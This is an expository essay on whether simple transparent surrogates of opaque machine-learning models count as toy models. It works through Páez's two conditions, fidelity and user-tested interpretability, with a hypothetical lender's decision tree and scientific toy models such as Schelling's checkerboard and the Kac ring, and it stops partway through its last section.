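# Transparent surrogates as toy models of opaque models, and the approximation and interpretability conditions they must meet

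## Opaque models, surrogates and toy models

A transparent surrogate is a simple model built to imitate a complicated one. The complicated model usually comes from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a mathematical rule until it fits a large number of past cases. Such a rule can predict well but be too intricate for anyone to follow from input to output. People can instead study the surrogate, which might be a handful of yes-or-no questions whose answers nearly match those of the complicated model. Surrogates are also called proxy models, emulators and metamodels.

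Surrogates are of interest partly for legal reasons. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine makes decisions about them, and Andrés Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), suggests that very simple surrogates could help companies comply. He makes a larger philosophical proposal by comparing the simplest surrogates with toy models, the drastically simplified models that physicists, ecologists and social scientists use to begin understanding something complex.

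A hypothetical lender feeds each loan application into a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of simple arithmetic. The inputs are 300 facts about the applicant, and the output is either "approve" or "refuse". The loan officers do not know what separates approved applicants from refused ones, so an analyst builds a decision tree with three questions. The first is whether the applicant has missed a debt payment in the past year. If they have, the second question is whether their savings would cover six months of instalments, and the output is "approve" if so and "refuse" if not. If they have not missed a payment, the third question is whether existing debts take more than 40 per cent of their income, and the output is "refuse" if so and "approve" if not. The analyst then runs 1,000 applicants through both models, and the outputs match for 900 of them.

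### Opaque and transparent models

Even if nothing about the lender's network is secret and its engineers can print out every number in it, they could not follow how it works. A single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, and the numbers interact in ways that no human can track. Páez takes his definition of opacity from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulations. Humphreys calls a process opaque when nobody can break it down into steps that are acceptable both individually and in combination. He also described a stronger kind of opacity, which a process has for a given person if that person is by nature unable to know everything about the process that matters.

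Transparency is the opposite of opacity, and the most useful test of it is practical. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), suggests that a person fully understands a model only if they can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The lender's tree passes this test, since an applicant with a pay slip and a bank statement can find her own result in under a minute.

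Two other forms can pass the same test. A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements that the reader goes down until one applies. A short linear formula adds or subtracts a few points for each fact and compares the total with a cut-off. But none of these forms guarantees transparency, and size matters more than type. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear formula with many terms could be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Molnar would keep the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and linear models with very few terms, "if at all". Researchers who compare such models also limit their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, describes capping the depth of decision trees so that a person can still take in the whole model and calculate its output.

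A decision tree can be large even when each decision takes only a few steps. The lender's tree has three questions and uses two of them for each applicant, so the difference is trivial. A full tree ten levels deep has 1,023 questions but uses only ten for each applicant. Someone could trace a single decision through it by hand without understanding the tree as a whole.

The inputs also have to mean something to the reader. A reader could easily compute the result of a decision tree that first split on "component 17" of a compressed spending record, but would learn nothing from it. Páez therefore limits his proposal to models whose inputs people recognise from their own surroundings. Even recognisable inputs can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear formula for flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old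 age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who took that weight as the effect of the vaccine would be mistaken, even though the arithmetic is fully visible.

### Fidelity and accuracy

If *f* is the opaque model and *g* the surrogate, the aim is for *g*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) on the inputs *x* that matter. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the benefit as reasoning directly with the surrogate instead of querying the original. It also distinguishes this approximation from the much stricter requirement that the two outputs be equal for every input in the domain. The lender's tree fails the stricter requirement because its output differed from the opaque model's for 100 of 1,000 applicants.

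Some surrogates are no easier to understand than their targets. Engineers build them to save computing time. Páez gives the example of a deep neural network compressed into a shallower one that was still a black box. Only a transparent surrogate is useful to the lender's staff and customers.

The 900 matches measure the tree's fidelity, which is how closely its outputs follow those of the network. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs follow what happens in the world, here whether people repay. Suppose that the lender had granted all 1,000 loans as a trial, and that the network's outputs turned out right for 850 applicants. With the same fidelity of 90 per cent, the tree could have been right about as few as 750 applicants or as many as 950. On each of the 100 disputed applicants, one model's output was approve and the other's was refuse, so exactly one of them was right. The tree was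 right about 750 applicants if the network was right about all 100 disputed ones. If the tree was right about all 100, it was right about 950 in total, which is more than the network.

Accuracy does not guarantee fidelity either. Suppose the analyst fits a second tree to the repayment records without consulting the network, and this tree is also right about 850 applicants. If each model's 150 mistakes fell on different people, the two could disagree on as many as 300 applicants. The second tree might be a good way to decide on loans, but it would be a poor guide to what the network does.

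A good surrogate copies its target's mistakes. Lipton retells the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, since hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had lived. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had saved them. A high-fidelity surrogate would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, which would give a doctor reading it a chance to object. If the surrogate's builder had corrected this pattern, the surrogate would be closer to medical truth but would represent the model less faithfully.

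### Global and local surrogates

The lender's tree is a global surrogate, because it imitates the network over the whole range of applicants the lender usually sees. A local surrogate imitates the opaque model only near a single input. Lipton describes a method, published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, that fits a short linear formula to the opaque model's behaviour near one chosen case. For a refused applicant, the analyst could make several hundred slightly altered copies of her application, run them through the network and fit a formula to the outputs. The formula might show that, for someone in her position, slightly higher savings would change the decision from refuse to approve. The same formula could be badly wrong for a self-employed applicant with a mortgage.

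The global tree has the opposite weakness. Its 90 per cent agreement with the network is an average over all applicants, and the refused applicant may be one of the 100 for whom the two outputs differ. According to Páez, local methods address why the model gave a particular output for a particular person, while a global surrogate addresses what the system does in general. His proposal concerns global surrogates.

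### Toy models in the sciences

Scientists often work with models they know to be false in most details. Toy models are the extreme case. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe them as extremely simple, strongly idealised and about some phenomenon. An idealisation is a deliberate distortion or omission that makes a model simpler than its target, the thing it represents. Simplicity and idealisation come in degrees, so no sharp line separates toy models from other models, though a large climate model that needs a computer simulation is clearly not a toy model.

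One of their examples is a model of the Earth's orbit that includes only the Sun, a single planet and the force of gravity. From Newton's laws, a student can derive that the planet travels approximately in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The omitted planets do pull on the Earth, but too weakly to spoil that result. The derivation explains why the orbit has this shape, and the student can trust the explanation because the model is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, a theory that has passed a great many tests on problems of this kind.

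The other standard example, a model of how neighbourhoods divide by race, is not based on such a theory. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) credits the first checkerboard models of this type to Sakoda, but the famous version is Thomas Schelling's, in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Schelling placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. He classed a counter as content if at least half of its neighbours in the eight surrounding squares were of its own kind. He moved each discontented counter to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and continued until no counter needed to move.

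At the start, about half of the average counter's neighbours were of its own kind. By the end, the share was four-fifths or more, and the proportion of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from about 10 per cent to around 40 per cent. A run with a different order of moves produced even more sorting. The rules did not require this much separation, since a regular mixture of the two kinds would have satisfied them for every counter. Schelling concluded that one can seldom infer people's motives from the pattern their combined choices produce.

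Summaries of Schelling's model sometimes understate how much the strength of the preference matters. Reutlinger and colleagues describe the model with a threshold of about 30 per cent. On Schelling's own boards, with equal numbers of the two kinds, segregation was only slight when the required share of like neighbours was about one-third, and became striking when it rose to one-half.

Schelling's model leaves out a lot, as he acknowledged. He set aside organised discrimination, legal and illegal, and the economic process that separates rich from poor, and he accepted that his own mechanism might rank only third behind them. Reutlinger and colleagues add that every agent in the model knows the colour of all its neighbours and can move whenever it likes, and that the people of Chicago and Detroit never started from a random distribution. *SocioVerse2* (2026) observes, in a simulation study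 of Chicago, that real cities also have irregular geography and more than two groups. Real households also weigh schools, safety, transport and cost along with the make-up of the street.

How much can be learned from the model despite all this is disputed. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls it profound on how individual actions can add up to outcomes that nobody wants, but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation began in America. Some evidence suggests that the lesson does not depend on the exact rule. *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025) reports a 1991 test in which Clark replaced the model's preferences with ones from American surveys. The real preferences did not match Schelling's assumptions but still produced segregation. This supports the claim that fairly mild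 preferences can be enough to divide a city, but does not establish whether they divided any particular city.

### The question about the lender's tree

The lender's tree has much in common with these models. It is at least as small, it ignores nearly all of the 300 facts the network uses, and people use it to reason about something they could not otherwise understand. The large difference is that the tree's target is another model, whereas the planet model and the checkerboard represent things in the world. If both the tree and the network approve a borrower who then fails to repay, the error counts against the network's accuracy but not against the tree as a surrogate, because the tree matched the network's decision.

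Páez accepts the name "toy model" for the simplest surrogates, so the lender may use it for its tree if the tree is simple enough. Before an applicant, a loan officer or a regulator relies on the tree, Páez requires that it approximate the network's performance to a reasonable degree and that user studies test whether people can interpret it. The lender's 900 matches bear on the first condition, but it has no evidence on the second yet because nobody has shown the tree to an applicant and checked how she understands it.

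## Deciding whether a surrogate is a toy model

Philosophers disagree about what a toy model is, so whether the lender's three-question tree counts as one depends on the definition. The tree meets the loose definition in Sjölin Wirling's *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, which describes toy models as very abstract, simple and highly idealised. Stricter definitions also specify what a toy model must be about or how it must relate to its target, and those requirements are harder to apply to a model of another model.

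### The three features

Reutlinger and colleagues require a toy model to be strongly idealised, to be extremely simple and to have a target phenomenon. By "extremely simple" they mean that the model represents only a few of the factors responsible for the phenomenon. A model can be extremely simple without being strongly idealised, and vice versa. They cite Peter Hedström's simulation of youth unemployment in Stockholm between 1993 and 1997 as a model that is neither. It contains 87,924 people, whose ages, marital status and work histories are based on demographic data, and whether someone finds a job depends partly on how many of their neighbours are out of work. Because of this realism, no researcher is likely to grasp the model as a whole.

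The lender's tree is certainly idealised. Besides omitting most of the application, it distorts some of what it keeps. An applicant whose debts take 39 per cent of her income and another whose debts take 41 per cent can get opposite outputs from the tree, although the network may treat them almost alike. (Philosophers call omissions Aristotelian idealisations and deliberate distortions Galilean ones.)

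Having few factors is not enough for the tree to meet the simplicity condition, because the definition requires those factors to be *responsible* for the phenomenon. The tree's second split is on savings, but the network's outputs might depend instead on something that usually goes with savings, such as years in the same job. Páez acknowledges that nothing guarantees that a surrogate and its target use exactly the same features. The 900 matching outputs do not show that they do, because a tree can match the network by using one feature as a stand-in for another.

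Reutlinger and colleagues distinguish models whose target is a phenomenon from models of data, such as a smooth curve drawn through scattered measurements. The analyst built the tree to reproduce the behaviour of a working system, which she can feed new applications at any time, so the tree is not a model of data in this sense. Whether another model can count as a phenomenon is a separate difficulty.

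### Embedded and autonomous toy models

Reutlinger and colleagues also divide toy models by whether a well-confirmed general theory supports them. An embedded toy model is a model of such a theory, meaning that the theory's laws hold in it. For example, the model of the Sun and a single planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. An autonomous toy model is not supported by such a theory, and Schelling's checkerboard model is the standard example.

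A model is not embedded in a theory just because it borrows the theory's mathematics. Reutlinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model of incomes by Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, which treats people like colliding gas molecules. At each step the model picks two people at random, pools their money, and gives a random fraction of the pool to one and the rest to the other. If they start with 30 and 70 units and the fraction is 0.2, they end with 20 and 80. Over a large population, these exchanges reproduce important features of the distribution of incomes in many real economies. The equations resemble those of statistical mechanics, the theory that explains the behaviour of gases from the motion of their molecules. Nobody has confirmed that this theory, which physicists have confirmed for gases, also holds for economies, so the income model is autonomous.

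The lender's tree is not embedded, even though the engineers know every equation in the network, because the analyst did not derive the tree from those equations and they do not hold in it. The tree is more like the MIT bag model in particle physics. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, is so hard to solve at low energies that physicists need large computer simulations, which Reutlinger and colleagues describe as functioning like a black box. The bag model keeps one central feature of the theory, that quarks never escape, and represents a particle such as the proton as a hard sphere in which quarks move freely. The theory inspired the bag model, but the bag model is not a model of the theory in the strict sense. Physicists justify it with an informal story connecting the two. Reutlinger and colleagues class it as autonomous and leave open what kind of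 understanding such models give.

The tree is similarly a simple substitute for a complete but unmanageable set of equations, so if it is a toy model at all, it is an autonomous one. This means the analyst has no theory for working out how much the omitted facts about an applicant matter, whereas an astronomer can use Newtonian mechanics to calculate how far each omitted planet pulls the Earth off its ellipse. Unlike the physicists, she can run the same applicant through both models and compare the outputs, and the case for the tree has to rest on these comparisons.

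### How Páez reaches his two conditions

Páez first sorts scientific toy models by what they are about. Some have no real target. He attributes this conception to Till Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher of economics, for whom a toy model presents a possible configuration of the world that contradicts a claim of impossibility. On that definition, the checkerboard model is useful because it refutes the belief that segregation can only come from strong racial hostility, and it does not need to resemble a real city such as Chicago. Other toy models concern a general class of things, such as parasitism or chemical bonding, rather than a particular instance. The most common kind represents a concrete target, as the planet model represents the Earth's orbit.

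Páez compares surrogates only with toy models that have a concrete target, because the lender's tree represents one particular network trained for one job. He anticipates the objection that people also use surrogates to ask what would have happened to a different applicant, which sounds like reasoning about something unreal. He answers that the applicant is imaginary in such a case but the network is the same.

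Páez thinks that fixed criteria for which surrogates are simple enough, such as a maximum of five questions, would be arbitrary, because researchers have very little evidence about which forms of model people find easier to understand. He cites a survey by Keane and colleagues in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one popular kind of explanation included a study with users. So he reasons from paradigm cases, as philosophers of science do when they discuss the checkerboard. His three cases are a list of if-then rules for stroke risk by Letham and colleagues, a weighted checklist for decisions about releasing defendants before trial by Jung and colleagues, and a decision tree for diabetes risk by Bastani and colleagues.

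The method is weaker here than in its original setting, where philosophers collected examples that scientists already called "toy models." Páez coined the term "toy surrogate model" and chose the cases himself. He concedes that their similarity to scientific toy models is not self-evident.

Páez next considers representation, the relation that makes one thing a model of another. Many philosophers explain it by a match between the model and its target, either an isomorphism, in which every part and relation in one has a counterpart in the other, or a looser similarity. Páez rejects both explanations for surrogates. A decision tree and a neural network are different kinds of algorithm, and they may rely on different features. An analyst can also usually build several surrogates that do equally well. A second tree for the lender might match the network for 900 applicants while using years of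 employment instead of savings. Researchers call this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Páez explains the multiplicity by saying that surrogates have no known ground truth. That is too strong, since the network supplies a definite correct output for every application, but there is no single correct way to summarise those outputs in three questions. Having several good summaries does not make structure irrelevant, just as having several good maps of a city does not make its layout irrelevant to mapping it. The multiplicity does support his more careful conclusion that structure alone cannot account for what people learn from a surrogate.

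He therefore turns to the pragmatic theories of representation of the philosophers Ronald Giere and Mauricio Suárez. In these theories, representation involves a user as well as a model and a target. The tree represents the network because the analyst presents it as a model of the network, for particular people with particular purposes. This explains why the tree is a model of the network but not the reverse, even though each one's outputs match the other's.

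However, intending something to represent a network isn't enough to make it informative. An analyst could announce that a coin represents the network, with heads for "approve", but nobody would learn anything about the network by tossing it. Páez quotes a version of this worry from the philosopher Tarja Knuuttila, who points out that if representation rests on people's purposes, it does little to explain how anyone learns from models. He therefore judges a surrogate by whether it lets people draw correct conclusions about the target and use the target successfully. The coin fails because its tosses would mispredict the decisions about half the time for a network that approved half its applicants.

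Whether a surrogate succeeds depends on who is using it. Páez borrows a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues that also fits the lender. Engineers build and maintain the network, clerks enter applications, loan officers act on the outputs, applicants are affected by the decisions, and regulators inspect the system. Past borrowers supplied the training records but need not use the network. An applicant wants to know what she could change, while a regulator wants to know whether an unlawful criterion affects anyone. The same tree could serve the applicant well and the regulator badly. If an unlawful criterion altered 20 decisions in 1,000, all 20 could be among the 100 on which the tree and the network disagree, and the tree might then not reveal the criterion.

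Páez's pragmatic view is one position in a continuing dispute. In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg criticize accounts based on resemblance and accounts based on the inferences a model permits, and propose an alternative called DEKI. *Representation and Artefactualism* starts from DEKI and tries to incorporate the best ideas of philosophers who regard models as tools. Someone who prefers such an account could still accept much of what Páez says about surrogates, since he too wants to know which conclusions about the target a user may draw.

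From this Páez arrives at two conditions. A surrogate must approximate the opaque model to a reasonable degree, and its interpretability must be studied with users. He writes that surrogates without such user studies "cannot be catalogued as toy models". Taken literally, this means the lender's tree is not yet a toy model.

### Whether a toy model should approximate its target

Páez requires toy surrogates to approximate their targets. This conflicts with his opening claim that toy models, unlike ordinary scientific models, are not meant to do so and sometimes do not represent anything. Luczak (2017), in *Talk about toy models*, would strengthen this objection, because he distinguishes toy models from both approximations and idealisations and argues that they can serve important purposes without representing anything.

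His main example is the Kac ring, which the mathematician Mark Kac introduced in 1959 to clarify an old puzzle about gases. Two gases that have mixed do not separate again, yet the laws governing their molecules work equally well backwards. Ludwig Boltzmann had derived this one-way behaviour in 1872 by assuming that the velocities of molecules about to collide are unrelated. Critics replied that reversing every molecule's velocity would return the gas to its starting state, and that a closed system must eventually come close to that state again anyway.

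Jebeile (2020), in *The Kac Ring or the Art of Making Idealisations*, illustrates the model with a ring of 25 sites, nine of them marked. Each site holds a black or white ball. At every tick all the balls move one site along, and a ball that leaves a marked site changes colour. Suppose that all the balls start white. After one tick nine are black and 16 are white, so the surplus of white balls is 7/25, or 0.28. To go further, Kac made the equivalent of Boltzmann's assumption, that the colour of a ball is unrelated to whether its site is marked. If μ is the fraction of marked sites and δ(*t*) is the surplus after *t* ticks, then

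δ(*t*) = (1 − 2μ)<sup>*t*</sup> δ(0).

With nine marked sites out of 25, the surplus shrinks to 0.28 of its previous value at each tick, so by the third tick the formula gives about 0.02, an almost even mixture. The formula implies that the mixture then stays even forever, but after 25 ticks every ball has passed all nine marked sites and changed colour nine times, so the whole ring is black. After 50 ticks it is white again. The assumption therefore cannot be strictly true of the ring, although it is a good approximation for a long time when the ring is very large. The ring shows that a reversible system that must return to its starting state can still look irreversible to anyone who watches it for a limited time.

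Nobody would use the ring to calculate anything about a particular gas. Luczak concludes that the ring serves its purpose without representing anything. Jebeile disagrees, arguing that Kac designed each idealisation so that the ring would still represent the general properties of irreversible behaviour. Both agree that physicists learn something from it. If Luczak is right, though, the ring is a poor precedent for the lender's tree, which is useless unless it correctly represents something about the network. Luczak again separates toy models from representational ones in a later paper, *Toys as tools for good science* (2023), and connects representation with the user's intentions. The analyst does intend her tree to represent the network, so on Luczak's usage it looks like a small representational model rather than a toy.

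A defender of Páez can answer that he has two kinds of approximation in mind. He mainly denies that toy models resemble their targets in structure, but he requires surrogates to come close to their targets in performance. The tree can meet this requirement even if its three questions do not resemble the network's layers at all. His opening generalisation about toy models is also too broad for his own examples. He lists Boyle's law as a toy model, and the law gives roughly the right pressure for many real gases under ordinary conditions. The planet model gives roughly the right orbit. Some toy models therefore approximate their targets in the respects that matter to their users, and surrogates can be among them.

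In *It's Not a Game*, Nguyen (2019) argues instead that a toy model can represent its target accurately, provided that people interpret it properly and stop expecting accuracy to require similarity. On his view, toy models trade precision for generality, and an idealised model may distort its target without misrepresenting it. The checkerboard model then supports the claim that a city whose residents mildly prefer neighbours like themselves is liable to become segregated, a weaker claim than that it will.

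The tree can be treated the same way. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 applicants had missed a payment and lacked the savings to cover six months, and that the network's output was "refuse" for 141 of them. The tree's output is "refuse" for all 150. That branch is false as a literal statement about the network, but true if interpreted as the claim that the network's output is "refuse" for more than nine in ten such applicants. An applicant who sees the diagram without this interpretation will probably read it literally, so the lender would have to supply the interpretation with the diagram.

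Interpreting the tree does not remove the need for fidelity, because a loose enough interpretation would make almost any tree accurate. For example, the claim that the network sometimes refuses people with low savings is likely to be true but nearly useless. The lender still needs a standard for how specific the true claims must be, and Páez's "reasonable degree" is a placeholder for that standard. On this point, the definitions of Reutlinger and colleagues and of Nguyen suit the tree much better than Luczak's does.

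### Models of models

In the sciences, Páez says, a toy model and a full-scale model usually share a target. A simple climate model and a large one are both about the climate. The lender's tree, however, is about the network, which is meant to predict repayment, not to uncover why people repay. Páez concludes that toy surrogates are a new object of study for theories of understanding. A critic could instead conclude that such a surrogate is not a toy model at all, because its target is only another model and it therefore lacks the third feature.

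Models of models are common in engineering. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) surveys the practice. An engineer comparing thousands of wing shapes lacks the computing time to run a full simulation of the airflow around each one, so she runs the simulation for a sample of them and trains a faster model, an emulator, on the results. The emulator's immediate target is the simulation. Similarly, climate scientists tune a model of a few equations until its global temperature follows that of a large climate model, then use the small model to explore many possible paths of future emissions.

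These precedents answer the objection that science has no models of models, but they do not make every emulator a toy model. Palar and colleagues distinguish the emulators they survey from the simplified, interpretable proxies used in explainable machine learning. Emulators are often opaque themselves and add another layer of uncertainty, so Páez distinguishes his surrogates from them. The small climate models are closer to toy models, because a student can follow a few equations. Unlike the lender's tree, they usually also describe the climate itself, through quantities such as the heat that the ocean absorbs. Such a model has two targets, so a scientist can check it against the large model or against measured temperatures.

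The Kac ring is a different kind of precedent, because this standard toy model was already partly about a piece of theoretical reasoning. Kac introduced it as an analogue of Boltzmann's classical solution, and physicists used it to see how an assumption affected an argument.

The definition by Reutlinger and colleagues also requires the target to be a "phenomenon". They use the word to exclude models of data, and they do not discuss models of machines. People can observe and experiment on a trained network running on a lender's computers. Its pattern of approvals and refusals is as real as the pattern of traffic on a road, and it affects people's lives. It seems reasonable to count that pattern as a phenomenon, which gives the tree a target of the required sort. A reader who sees that missed payments lead to "refuse" may still conclude that people who miss payments will default again, but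 the tree was built to model the network's decisions and does not support conclusions about borrowers.

### Rules learned from outcomes

Not all of the paradigm cases seem to be surrogates. The diabetes tree qualifies, because Páez describes it as extracted from a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. In the other two cases, as he describes them, the simple model seems to have learned from outcomes in the world, which would make it a competitor of the opaque model rather than a copy. Letham and colleagues, he reports, drew their rules from medical data and compared the resulting lists with opaque models trained on the same data. Jung and colleagues fitted a simple formula to records of defendants, rounded its weights to whole numbers, and compared its decisions with those of random forests.

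This matters because evidence that one model can compete with another doesn't show that it is a surrogate for it. To show that a checklist can compete with a random forest, researchers compare how often each is right. But two equally accurate models can still disagree about many individuals, as with the lender's second tree. Páez's first condition, "approximate the target model's performance", is ambiguous because it could mean approximating the model's outputs or its success rate. The rules and the checklist may satisfy the second reading, but his account of them gives no evidence about whether they satisfy the first. Only the first reading fits his formula for a surrogate, and only a model that satisfies it can show an applicant what the network does.

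Páez might reply that a model's origin does not determine what it represents. He says that toy surrogates provide rules "mined from the data or extracted directly from the model", so he apparently accepts both kinds of rules. His pragmatic view of representation supports this reply. If a hospital adopts an opaque model of stroke risk and gives its doctors the rule list as a guide to that model, the list represents the model for those doctors, whatever its authors intended. The hospital would have to show that the list's outputs match the model's, which it could do quickly if it still had the patients' records.

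If this reply is right, the rule list and the checklist could still be surrogates, but they are not examples of surrogates that have already met the conditions. They are better taken as illustrations of size and form, showing how short a useful set of rules can be. That leaves the diabetes tree as almost the only paradigm case, and one case is a weak basis for deciding what the category includes.

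### A name that depends on a user study

Páez's second condition has odd results if a surrogate must meet it to be called a toy model. Suppose the lender tests its tree on applicants in June and they understand it. The tree would then become a toy model in June, although nobody had changed its questions. People called the checkerboard a toy model without first running a user study. Whether the tree counts as a toy model would also depend on the audience, since loan officers may find it obvious while applicants who don't know the word "instalment" get lost after the second question.

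Dependence on an audience is the easier half to defend, since the scientific definition of a toy model already includes it. Reutlinger and colleagues describe toy models as ones that experts in a field can easily grasp. They add that an ecologist may gain understanding from a model in population ecology while a statistical physicist gains none. A scientist's training normally ensures that she can follow the toy models of her own field, which is perhaps why nobody thinks to test whether she can. Páez has in mind patients, defendants and borrowers, who share no such training, so we can't know whether they easily grasp a model without testing it.

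Reutlinger and colleagues treat grasping as a matter for cognitive science, so philosophy does not replace the check. They discuss a criterion proposed by Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A loan officer would meet a similar standard for the tree if she saw, without tracing every branch, that extra savings can change the output only for applicants who have missed a payment. A researcher can ask officers or applicants questions to find out whether they do see this.

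The other half of the objection, about the date of the test, has more force. Páez conflates being simple enough for an audience with having been shown to be simple enough. A surrogate is simple enough if members of its audience can understand it, and a user study is evidence that they can. Likewise, a bridge can be strong enough for lorries before an engineer tests it. This amendment keeps most of what Páez wants. He holds that only user studies can show at what size a growing decision tree stops being a toy model, and this can be true even if that limit exists before anyone runs a study. Nor would every new tree need its own study if earlier studies had covered similar trees and similar people.

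With that amendment, the lender can call its tree a toy model because of its size, idealisations and target, but it cannot yet tell applicants that they can understand the tree.

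## Deciding which distortions are acceptable

Every toy model distorts its target, so a critic of the lender's tree has to show that a particular distortion does harm, not just that parts of the tree are false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares two scientific models, one successful and one unsuccessful, that both contain deliberate falsehoods.

### The gas law and the nitrogen model

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P* and volume *V* of a gas to the amount of gas *n* and its temperature *T*, with *R* a constant. It rests on the false assumption that the particles of a gas do not interact. When the pressure is low and the temperature high, their interactions have almost no effect on how these quantities are related. Physicists can check this with a more accurate formula, the virial equation:

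*PV*/*nRT* = 1 + *B*(*n*/*V*) + *C*(*n*/*V*)<sup>2</sup> + …

The coefficients *B* and *C* account for the forces between particles. In a thin gas, *n*/*V* is so small that the added terms almost vanish, leaving the ideal gas law. At high pressure the terms are too large to ignore, and physicists use other laws, such as the van der Waals equation. Physicists therefore know what the ideal gas law leaves out and when the omission matters.

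One example of a failure is a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. Sullivan reports that farms got a disproportionate share of the blame as a result, and that the cut-off was dropped.

Suppose a motorway and a group of farms each deposit 100 tonnes of nitrogen, and 40 tonnes from each source land more than 5 kilometres away. The model would count only 60 tonnes from the motorway but all 100 from the farms, raising the farms' share from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent. If the modellers had cut off both sources at 5 kilometres, the totals would have been too low but the shares would have been right. The cut-off might also have done little harm in a study of the land beside a motorway. It failed because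 people used the model to compare roads with farms, and how far road nitrogen travels affects that comparison.

### Two ways to justify an idealisation

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) is an influential attempt to sort the ways scientists idealise. In *Idealization* (2014), Elliott-Graves and Weisberg call the three kinds Galilean, minimalist and multiple-model, and argue that each has its own justification. The first two matter most for a single surrogate.

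A Galilean idealisation is a distortion that makes a problem solvable now and that scientists can correct later. The philosopher Ernan McMullin described the practice in 1985, with Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom as one of his examples. Luo and Chua (2026) trace the model's history in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. Bohr ignored relativity, although an electron in a low orbit moves fast enough for relativity to have some effect. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativity to the model. His version predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved much more slowly than light. Physicists could then see that Bohr's main results did not depend on leaving relativity out.

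A minimalist idealisation, also called Aristotelian, keeps only the difference-makers, the factors whose change would alter the outcome. According to the philosopher Michael Strevens, a modeller may distort everything else because it is irrelevant to the explanation. Nobody needs to correct such a distortion later. Sullivan points out that physicists could replace the gas law with a more accurate equation, but the simple law shows that interactions between particles hardly matter in a thin gas, which the accurate equation obscures.

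One model can contain both kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model of the planets that ignores most of their properties and treats them as perfect spheres. The lender's tree also contains both. Leaving out an applicant's years in her current job could be a minimalist idealisation, if the network's output hardly depends on them. The sharp line at 40 per cent of income cannot be one, because the tree keeps debt as a difference-maker and then distorts it. The lender has to show that few applicants are close enough to the line for the error to matter, or else refine it.

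*Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be split into accurate parts that explain and inaccurate parts that do no harm. This challenges what *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes as the standard view, which defends idealisations as harmless distortions of irrelevant details. The tree has the same difficulty, because the best place for one split depends on the others. If the analyst removed the question about missed payments, the 40 per cent line might no longer be the best one. She therefore has to recheck each distortion whenever she changes the tree.

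### Approximations and idealisations

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which philosophers often conflate. An approximation is an inexact description of the target. An idealisation is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly.

His example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a medium with a friction coefficient *k*. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, its speed after time *t* is

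*v*(*t*) = (*g*/*k*)(1 − e<sup>−*kt*</sup>) = *gt* − *gkt*<sup>2</sup>/2 + *gk*<sup>2</sup>*t*<sup>3</sup>/6 − …

When *k* is small, the first term, *gt*, describes the early part of the fall almost exactly. Used this way, *v* = *gt* is an approximation. Adding that the body falls as if in a vacuum introduces an idealisation, a second, imaginary body whose speed is exactly *gt*. Similarly, the gas law is only roughly true of the air in a tyre, but Jones points out in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that it is exactly true of a gas of non-interacting point masses.

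The approximation gets less accurate over time. If *k* is 0.1 per second, *gt* is about 5 per cent too high after one second and 58 per cent too high after ten. Norton sets no general limit on the error, since 10 per cent may be excellent for one purpose and hopeless for another.

The difference between the two matters because a second system has many properties, and some of them may be misleading. A clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how blocks stack, but not if the question is whether they float. Norton also gives a geometrical example, in which a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, but its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. So 2.36 is a good approximation of the ratio for very long ellipsoids, but the cylinder is a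 poor idealisation of them in this respect.

The lender has both an approximation and an idealisation. The approximation is the statement that the network outputs "refuse" for more than nine in ten applicants who have missed a payment and lack savings, which anyone can test by counting. The tree is an idealisation, a second working system from which readers will draw further conclusions. They may conclude that savings affect the network's output, or that savings are unimportant for people who have paid on time, but the 900 matching outputs do not show whether either is true.

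### Páez's argument that surrogates are neither kind

Páez denies that toy surrogates are Galilean idealisations, although both make something intractable manageable. Scientists adopt a Galilean idealisation while they wait for better mathematics or faster computers to correct it, but nobody is waiting to correct a surrogate. A completely corrected surrogate, Páez writes, "would become the very object it is meant to explain."

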